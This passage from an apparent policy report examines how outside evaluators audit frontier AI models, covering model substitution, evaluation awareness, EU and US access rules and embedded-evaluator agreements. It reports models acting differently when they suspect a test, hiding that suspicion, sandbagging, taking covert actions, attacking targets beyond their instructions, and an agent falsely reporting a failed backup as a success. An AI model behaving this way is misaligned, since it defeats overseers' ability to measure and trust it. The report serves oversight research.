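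All these methods need a reference, and only the developer has the weights of a closed model. The test by Gao and colleagues needs only text, so the evaluator can instead save answers during the audit and later compare them with answers from the public product. The newer test needs the model's scores for text that the evaluator supplies. Some APIs return the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but these are not enough. With only those tokens, detection fell from 69% to 8% in one setting with long answers.

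The provider may also recognise the check. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends benchmark questions and queries such as "What model are you?" to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Evaluators can make their checks harder to recognise by sending ordinary-looking prompts from accounts that do not identify them.

### Fingerprints of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing even one weight produces a different code. A developer could publish the code for each model, with a digital signature to prove where it came from. The evaluator would then compare the audited model's code with that of the public model. This comparison has almost no statistical error, but on its own it has the same weakness as a chip's identification code, because a dishonest provider can return the right code while running a different model.

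Attestation closes that gap because the processor itself signs a statement of which model it is running. Cai and colleagues call this the most robust defence against substitution. However, the developer would have to use such hardware to serve its customers as well as the evaluator. Outsiders would also need to be able to inspect the software that runs the model and to verify the fingerprints.

An exact fingerprint may be stricter than an evaluator wants. Providers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run, and this changes the fingerprint completely. Whether the rounded model counts as the same one depends on what the audit measured. Cai and colleagues found that rounding the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 lowered its score on a general knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%. Rounding the 8-billion-weight version lowered its score on a difficult mathematics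 test from 20.4% to 15.2%.

### What counts as the same model

Ordinary updates are the most common reason the tested model differs from the one in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the version Apollo Research tested before release as near-final and representative. Readers have to trust that nothing important changed between that version and the final one. The card also says that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI evaluated at launch.

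One product name can also cover several models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of biology questions to Anthropic's Fable 5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8. An evaluator who tested the public product for biological risks would learn mostly about Opus 4.8. Conversely, two products can use the same model. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, those two differ only in that Fable has additional classifiers. They would have the same fingerprint, but an evaluator could get quite different answers from them.

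A system prompt can have a similar effect. One provider in the study by Mei and colleagues openly adds its own instructions to every request, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. These flags are false alarms if the evaluator wants to know which weights the provider is running, but correct if the evaluator wants to know whether customers get the behaviour that the audit measured. To answer both questions, the evaluator needs the fingerprint and a record of the system prompt, filters, routing rules and sampling settings for both the audited and public versions.

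### Models that recognise a test

Even if all of those match, a model may detect that it is being tested. During a 2025 test for political flattery, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, *'I think you're testing me'*, 2025). The testers themselves called the test somewhat clumsy. Anthropic later withheld the full results of some extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model so often recognised them as tests. Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

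This evaluation awareness seems to be growing. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At its highest effort, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo Research had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost no evaluation awareness until recently, but came close to American ones within a few months.

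A model's written output can greatly understate how often it recognizes an evaluation. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. An evaluator who read only the text would have thought that evaluation awareness was falling, when it had risen.

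For its Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used a tool that describes the model's activations in plain language to look for awareness of being tested. It first removed transcripts in which the scenario openly mentioned testing or monitoring. In the rest, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. Apollo Research divides most of that 7.6% into 6.5% unverbalized and 0.8% verbalized. The remaining 0.3% is probably a third category in the card, for turns where both the text and the activations showed awareness.

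For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions and found unverbalized awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%, so the tool does not flag awareness everywhere. But coding sessions are much less dramatic than the audit scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rate could be higher in real high-stakes situations. A probe built for the same purpose agreed only weakly with the first tool, so the 6.5% is a rough estimate.

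### How awareness changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test might behave exactly as it would otherwise. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the rest of the test the same.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers could remove the reasoning only from runs that contained it. Because the rate moved in opposite directions under the two edits, the editing itself is unlikely to have caused the change. The results also suggest that a test in which o3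 often suspected an evaluation could have missed almost half of its covert actions.

Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview by suppressing three activation patterns linked to being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The model then mentioned evaluations less often and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase was in helping with harmful requests, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small. Suppressing random patterns had weaker effects or no significant effect. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it.

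However, steering can easily fail to show an effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the activations of 35 open models differed clearly between tests and real use, but steering a single layer in three models barely changed their behaviour. Anthropic had steered all the layers at once. If an interface let evaluators change only one layer, they might wrongly conclude that awareness of being tested did not affect behaviour.

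*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose output includes a marker that is highly sensitive to signs of an evaluation. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and overall, prompts reduced it more than steering did. Telling the model that it was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a company can also test a deployed model. A more capable model may not believe such statements.

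*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which the author calls very tentative, on a task where Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%, so awareness of being tested can matter much more in one version than in the previous one.

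Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, examined how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models studied did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test improved its performance substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made its performance substantially worse. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might push past a restriction that it would respect in real work.

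The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar uncertainty with GPT-6 Astra. In simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside its instructions, but it frequently considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can get hurt, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality.

These experiments needed very different kinds of access:

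| Experiment | Functions the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Removing or inserting o3's thoughts about evaluation | Raw chain of thought, and a way to edit it and have the model continue |
| Measuring unverbalized awareness in Mythos Preview | Reading activations |
| Suppressing awareness in Mythos Preview | Steering activations at many layers |
| Telling Fable 5.2 that it is in a benchmark | Prompts |
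| Telling OpenAI's agents the purpose of a test | Prompts, plus chain of thought to find out what they had assumed |

Developers do not always publish how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, even when they have the access needed to measure it. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't correct the card's other results for the effect. An outside evaluator with access to steering could try to measure it.

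### Testing in real use

Volkswagen's software went undetected in official tests for years. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars had passed in the laboratory. The researchers found this difference without access to the engine's software, but their road tests did not explain it. Volkswagen admitted to the software only in September 2015, after regulators ran further tests and pressed it for an explanation. With access to the software, the regulators could have looked for the cause themselves.

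The AI equivalent of a road test is to examine what a model does for real users. Hsu and Arnesen found their gap only because they could compare the evaluations with records of real use. An outside evaluator would need the same records, which contain customers' private conversations and files.

OpenAI has tried a compromise it calls deployment simulation. To test GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra complete that step. Another model imitated the responses of the software tools. According to OpenAI, a judge that had to pick the real transcript from each pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. That is far below the rate in Apollo Research's tests, but well above the 0.76%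 in the original conversations, which came from several models. An outsider could repeat this test with access to the past tasks, the product's system prompt and tools, and the raw chain of thought.

Realistic tasks can also miss misbehaviour that occurs only in rare circumstances. Road tests avoid this problem because a car pollutes on every journey, so a few trips were enough to expose Volkswagen. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600. An evaluator who examined 1,000 such tasks would have roughly an even chance of seeing no serious misbehaviour, and would probably never encounter an opportunity for sabotage or a request for help with a weapon. Evaluators still have to invent scenarios to test for those, and a model may recognise the scenarios as tests.

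## What laws and voluntary standards require developers to open

Most of the access described so far depended on the developer's consent. In the European Union, the regulator can by law demand access to a model, and has had detailed rules for doing so since 10 August 2026. A bill in the US House of Representatives would give licensed evaluators a right of access to the largest developers. Other arrangements depend on contracts and public promises, and in autumn 2026 people disagreed about what some of those promises meant.

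### The EU's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (consolidated text) lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models on two grounds. The office may check whether a company is complying with the Act if the information it has requested is not enough. It may also investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, in particular after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. In either case, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

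Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" to ask the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Under Article 101 of the Act, a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means and tools". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires each access decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a reply) and throughput. Without such requirements, a company could technically comply by providing an API that was too slow to use. A test that produces 200 million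 tokens takes about 23 days at 100 tokens per second and 28 hours at 2,000.

The regulation lists several kinds of access that the Commission may request. Most of the functions that evaluators ask for fit somewhere in the list:

| Access listed in the regulation | Functions it could provide |
|---|---|
| APIs | Prompts, sampling controls, log-probabilities, chain of thought |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state during an interaction | Reading and steering activations, editing a chain of thought |
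| Model weights | Gradients, fine-tuning, rerunning a query to check an answer |
| Source code and hosting infrastructure | Examining filters and routing, checking which model customers receive |
| Internal access, including everything employees have | Helpful-only models, internal testing tools |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the regulation does not define these terms or name activations, gradients, fine-tuning or helpful-only models. But a decision that used the whole list would go beyond even AL3, because the Commission could obtain the weights.

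The Commission can demand access that includes, "but is not limited to", everything the company's employees have. A company therefore can't put a function out of reach by keeping its own testers from using it, as it could under access parity. The company must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. However, the access has to suit the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission could not justify demanding the weights merely because they might be useful later.

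The Commission can also require a company to switch off logging that would record the Commission's use of the model, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. This addresses the evaluator's side of the mutual privacy problem by preventing the company from collecting the test questions from its own logs. But those logs might also have revealed the use of a stolen login or an attempt to copy the model. The regulation does not specify how the Commission would check that the logging is off. An attestation from a secure enclave could help.

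None of this requires a company to build anything before it receives an order to provide access. A company can usually add a steering endpoint later, which is an advantage of software over chips, but it can't recover records it never kept, such as the exact times of its agents' actions, which were missing from OpenAI's transcripts.

The power may also not cover models that a company never releases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it might not have covered the internal prototype that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack.

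### Experts and secrecy in an EU evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can build a standing list through a public call for applicants, then choose experts from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through public procurement.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI company. It must also consider earlier appointments and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts with such contracts, which is probably wise, because a strict ban would exclude some of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models. METR and Apollo Research, for example, both had agreements with OpenAI in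 2026.

Experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. The company under evaluation may object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment because of an objection only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria. A company therefore has little chance of delaying an evaluation by objecting to the expert.

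More detailed secrecy rules apply once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can require a company to justify each claim that a document contains business secrets, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. To disclose something over the company's objection, the Commission has to adopt a reasoned decision and wait at least another week.

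The accused company can usually see the full file only through outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass the contents to the company's staff. If one of these lawyers or experts goes to work for the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they have to report it and give assurances that they no longer have the documents. Similar rules could apply to evaluators of AI systems, since developers worry that evaluators will carry ideas to a rival.

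The Commission could see much more than METR or Apollo Research has seen at any company, but the public could learn less because the regulation does not require anyone to publish the results of an evaluation.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, covers the more routine work of outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories commit to having independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. After release, they also commit to giving some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code specifies these kinds of access but qualifies the commitments with words such as "adequate",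 so the company makes the first judgement about how much access is enough.

### The FRONTIER Act and state laws

Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still a bill, companies would instead have outside evaluators permanently. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, and shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September.

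The strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to continuously assess whether the developer's safeguards against catastrophic risks were adequate. The bill defines these as risks of a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack without human oversight, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike the EU's power, the assessment would expressly cover models that the developer uses only internally.

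Section 5(e) contains three rules on access:

- On request, the developer must give the evaluator timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment.
- The developer may impose reasonable security and confidentiality requirements, but they must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.
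- The evaluator's report must describe any material limit on the scope of the assessment, the access or the information available.

The bill's reporting rule would add almost no work and could be very useful. METR and Apollo Research have had to negotiate the right to describe the limits on their work. The bill would legally require evaluators to report these limits, so readers could tell a model that passed a test from one that nobody was able to test properly.

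The bill's access rule covers staff and records, which the EU regulation mentions only indirectly, but it doesn't specify any technical functions. A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether "systems" includes steering a model's activations, and whether steering is "reasonably necessary". The bill provides no quick way to settle this. The evaluator could refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an order and a penalty of up to $1 million per day. But the Commerce Department would have to write minimum requirements for assessments, and it could specify the functions there.

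The penalty of $1 million a day for each violation is small for companies of this size. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $1.5 billion. A single violation would have to last about four years to cost as much. The court order may therefore be a greater threat than the penalty.

Evaluators would have their own reasons to insist on access, because the Commerce Department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it verified turned out not to keep risks at an acceptable level. The evaluator could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution but the developer had not acted. The developer would still choose which licensed evaluator to hire, so it could look for an undemanding one, although the bill requires evaluators to be independent of the AI industry and orders an annual government report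 on the market for their services.

At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, privacy and a few other interests, and would have to describe and justify the redactions. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it and could look at the full text. No such outside review exists for the redactions that OpenAI and Anthropic have made in METR's reports.

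Smaller developers would face a lighter audit. The threshold is $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework, which is easier than judging whether the framework is good enough. The auditor would also have a right of access to records, staff and systems, but the developer could forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. An auditor who can't keep transcripts will find it hard to defend a disputed finding.

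Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, the first compulsory assessment under section 5 would probably be well over a year away. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to start an assessment within a year of the first licence.

State law can require much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law as signed did not require an outside audit or give anyone a right of access. In December 2025, New York's governor and legislature agreed to model the state's RAISE Act largely on California's law.

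### Promises of employee-like access

Governments also test models by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The companies' promises in September 2026 went further in one respect by covering what evaluators could see inside the company as well as which models they could query.

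Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to examine training as well as finished models and to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, it noted that it had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

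*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of that arrangement. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is close to access parity, but only for one evaluator at one company.

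On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Organisation | Main question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
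| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? | Six weeks with a few models, including at least one internal model, plus raw chains of thought and selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show about problems in training? | Model internals |

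Goodfire's work is notable because, at the start of 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box access to a closed model. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it closely resembles contract work. It shows that OpenAI can let outsiders study a model's internals, but it doesn't yet show that OpenAI will allow this for an audit with public results.

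NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

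The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Still, Transluce received training checkpoints and internal monitoring records, which is more than most earlier evaluators got. These bear directly on whether training taught a model to hide bad behaviour, a question METR said it could not answer when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. The lack of free conversation also matters, because new employees often learn which documents and tools exist from colleagues' casual remarks.

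Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is unusually clear about what happens when OpenAI refuses access. Transluce's staff may request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can reject individual members of Transluce's team over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Under the EU regulation, a company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

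Transluce plans to document these conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for the minimum conditions under which evaluators work. Although such a standard can't make a developer open anything, it can make arrangements easier to compare, because readers won't have to piece together each evaluator's terms from blog posts and news reports. Evaluators who follow the same standard may also find it easier to turn down poor terms, though a company could then look for an evaluator who will accept them.

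*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) goes further, arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority seems stronger, because METR would still work at Anthropic's discretion even if it reduced its social ties. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's employees, but a bank can't end its supervisor's authority.

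### The dispute over publication

An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to publish its findings. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

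The companies were worried that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. According to one of those people, the companies discussed having employees observe the evaluators and preventing evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure could hurt the evaluators, since few organisations can do this work and METR and Apollo Research both test models from several companies. Constant observation would also discourage employees from speaking frankly.

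Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with what matters for judging a model's risk. This overlap is the hardest part of the dispute. For example, how fast AI is speeding up a company's research is both a commercial secret and an important fact about danger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That request is easier to accept, because a delay does not remove the finding and can prevent attackers from using it.

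Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. Сизов reports that the company can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

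Those terms did not apply to the heavily redacted assessment of AI research at Anthropic that METR released on 5 November, from which the company could remove any non-public information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some of the redactions difficult to describe without revealing the secret, so a right to comment on redactions can't fully replace a right to publish.

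OpenAI's agreements contain restrictions of their own:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.
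- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The board committee will receive its full findings.

The restriction on internal models is the most serious because an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator who found such a model dangerous could tell the board committee but not publish the results.

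Anthropic argues for redaction because some information could help malicious actors or competitors. It proposes that evaluators see this information and publish reasoned conclusions, roughly as in a financial audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that it is too early for this because companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or reject. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. If a model does well on an alignment test, it can be hard to tell whether training merely taught it to do well on the test.

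METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. When experts disagree about what evidence means, one evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for letting others examine it. Publishing a conclusion without the evidence is more acceptable for narrow factual questions, such as whether a company had switched off its filters during a test.

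### Comparing the rules on access

| Arrangement | Who can demand or request access | Functions named | Who decides on limits | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 92 and the 2026 regulation | The Commission | APIs, weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, inspecting and modifying the system's state | The Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
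| EU Code of Practice | Nobody has an individual right, but signatories undertake to provide access | Most capable version, chain of thought, version with the fewest safeguards | The company, under the Commission's supervision | The Commission may investigate under the Act |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | A licensed evaluator that the developer hires | None | The developer, if the limits are narrowly tailored | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or a court order |
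| FRONTIER Act, other large developers | An auditor that the developer hires | None | The developer, for security reasons | The same |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | METR | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Anthropic | No legal penalty, but METR may comment on redactions |
| OpenAI's agreement with Transluce | Transluce | Raw chain of thought, selected models and internal tests | OpenAI | Appeal to executives and a board committee, then a public account |

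The EU's power is the strongest on paper because the Commission itself decides how much access it needs. But the Commission has to start a new procedure each time, so the power is better suited to investigating a serious suspicion than to checking every new model. The FRONTIER Act would provide regular assessments and published reports. Its weakness is that the developer would set the limits on access first, and an evaluator who thought them too strict would have to persuade the Attorney General to act.

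The voluntary agreements have the practical advantage of already producing results. METR published its findings about research at Anthropic less than two months after Amodei's promise. Legislators may also learn from these agreements which functions evaluators actually use. However, a company that offers generous terms while relations are good can narrow them after an embarrassing report.

Neither the EU's power nor the American bill gives access rights to evaluators in general. A university group that discovered a worrying behaviour through a public API could not demand the model's raw chain of thought or activations. It would have to persuade the developer to cooperate, or hope that the Commission or a licensed evaluator investigated.

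## What a mandated audit interface could specify, and what it would cost

A right of access still leaves engineers to decide what form the access takes. The FRONTIER Act specifies no technical functions, and the EU regulation lists only broad categories such as APIs and weights. The committees that wrote the chip standards faced the same task and defined "test access" as pins, instructions and files. The specification below is illustrative and draws on their work and on the evidence about what evaluators use. No legislature or standards body has proposed it.

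### An illustrative specification

| Part of the chip standards | Counterpart for AI | What the specification would require |
|---|---|---|
| Test access port | Authenticated endpoint | The same login method and request format at every developer |
| Mandatory instructions | Core functions | Sampling controls, raw chain of thought, log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, plain-text continuation, answers the evaluator begins, filters on or off, a helpful-only version, fine-tuning of a separate copy |
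| Optional instructions | Optional functions | Standard names and formats for reading activations, steering and gradients |
| Private instructions | Proprietary functions | The developer may keep the workings secret, but must list each function, its purpose and who uses it |
| Description file | Machine-readable list of functions | Supported functions, their limits and the permission each one needs |
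| Identification code | Signed model version | A fingerprint of the weights, plus a record of the system prompt, filters, routing and sampling settings |
| Wrapper around a core | Hosted execution | The evaluator's code runs beside the model, where neither side can read the other's secrets |
| Locked segments | Graded permissions | Each login opens only certain functions and expires on a set date |
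| Built-in self-test | Attested developer-run tests | The developer runs a fixed test, and the hardware signs which model and code produced the result |

The core gives much deeper access than boundary scan's four mandatory instructions, which reach only a chip's pins. It includes plain-text continuation and answers begun by the evaluator because they were among the most effective tools in AuditBench and cost a developer almost nothing. It includes fine-tuning because training on a single example restored the hidden abilities of both underperforming models in the sandbagging game.

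Activations, steering and gradients are optional because the evidence for them is mixed and the security risk is higher. A parity clause would make them compulsory for any developer whose own safety testers use them, so developers would have to declare their proprietary functions. The chip standards don't require such a declaration.

An entry in the description file might list the layers the endpoint can steer (1 to 80), the number of such requests it accepts a day (10,000) and the permission level required (the second). An evaluator's software could read the file to determine which tests it can run. The file could be wrong, as wrapper descriptions sometimes are, so somebody would have to check it against the endpoint's behaviour before the first audit.

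The specification also needs rules for requests that fail. On a chip, any unassigned instruction code must act as BYPASS, so the result is never undefined. An AI endpoint should return an explicit error for a function it lacks, mark every reply that a filter changed, and name the model version that wrote each answer. Otherwise an evaluator could spend a week asking biology questions without knowing that a different model was answering them.

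Hosted execution is the least mature part. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried mutually protected evaluations in secure enclaves on Nvidia's H100 processors, using a framework called PySyft, but only with small models that were not in production. Until this works at full scale, audits could use a supervised room or a neutral intermediary instead.

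### One audit from request to record

For example, an evaluator might want to know whether an AI agent that looks after a company's servers ever tells the user that a failed backup succeeded. Each test shows the agent a record of a failed backup and asks it to report the result to the user. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The evaluator writes down the test plan and deposits a fingerprint of it in a public log. Nobody can then change the plan unnoticed after seeing the results.
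2. The evaluator logs in. The endpoint checks the login's permissions and returns the description file.
3. The evaluator asks for the version that customers use, receives its signed record, and names that version in every later request.
4. The evaluator tests the connection. For one prompt, the endpoint reports a probability of 80% for the answer "yes". In 400 samples, "yes" should then appear about 320 times, and between 304 and 336 times in 95% of such checks. A count far outside that range suggests that the scores and the answers come from different models or settings.
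5. The evaluator uploads the encrypted tasks and scoring program to the hosted environment. The developer can see how many queries run and which functions they use, but not the questions.
6. The model answers 30,000 tasks and gives two false reports. In 9,000 of its chains of thought, it mentions that this may be a test.
7. The evaluator therefore asks for permission to steer, suppresses the activation pattern linked to being tested, and repeats the run. The model now gives 21 false reports. Suppressing a random pattern instead gives three.
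8. The hosted environment signs the record, and the public log stores its fingerprint.

Two false reports in 30,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 124,000 and 1 in 4,200. For 21 in 30,000, the range is 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 930. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. General damage from steering is also unlikely to explain it, because the random pattern had little effect. The plain test probably understated the rate of false reports about tenfold. An evaluator limited to the core functions would have seen the warning in the chains of thought but could not have measured its effect this way.

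The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Signed fingerprint and settings |
| Test plan | Fingerprint deposited before the run |
| Functions used | Sampling, chain of thought, log-probabilities, steering |
| Functions refused | None |
| Queries | 30,000 plain, 30,000 steered, 30,000 with a random pattern |
| Result | 2, 21 and 3 false reports |
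| Valid until | The developer changes the weights, system prompt or filters |

A common format would let readers compare results from different evaluators. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) already offers a shared schema and a community repository for evaluation results, and a standard could add the fields on access to that schema.

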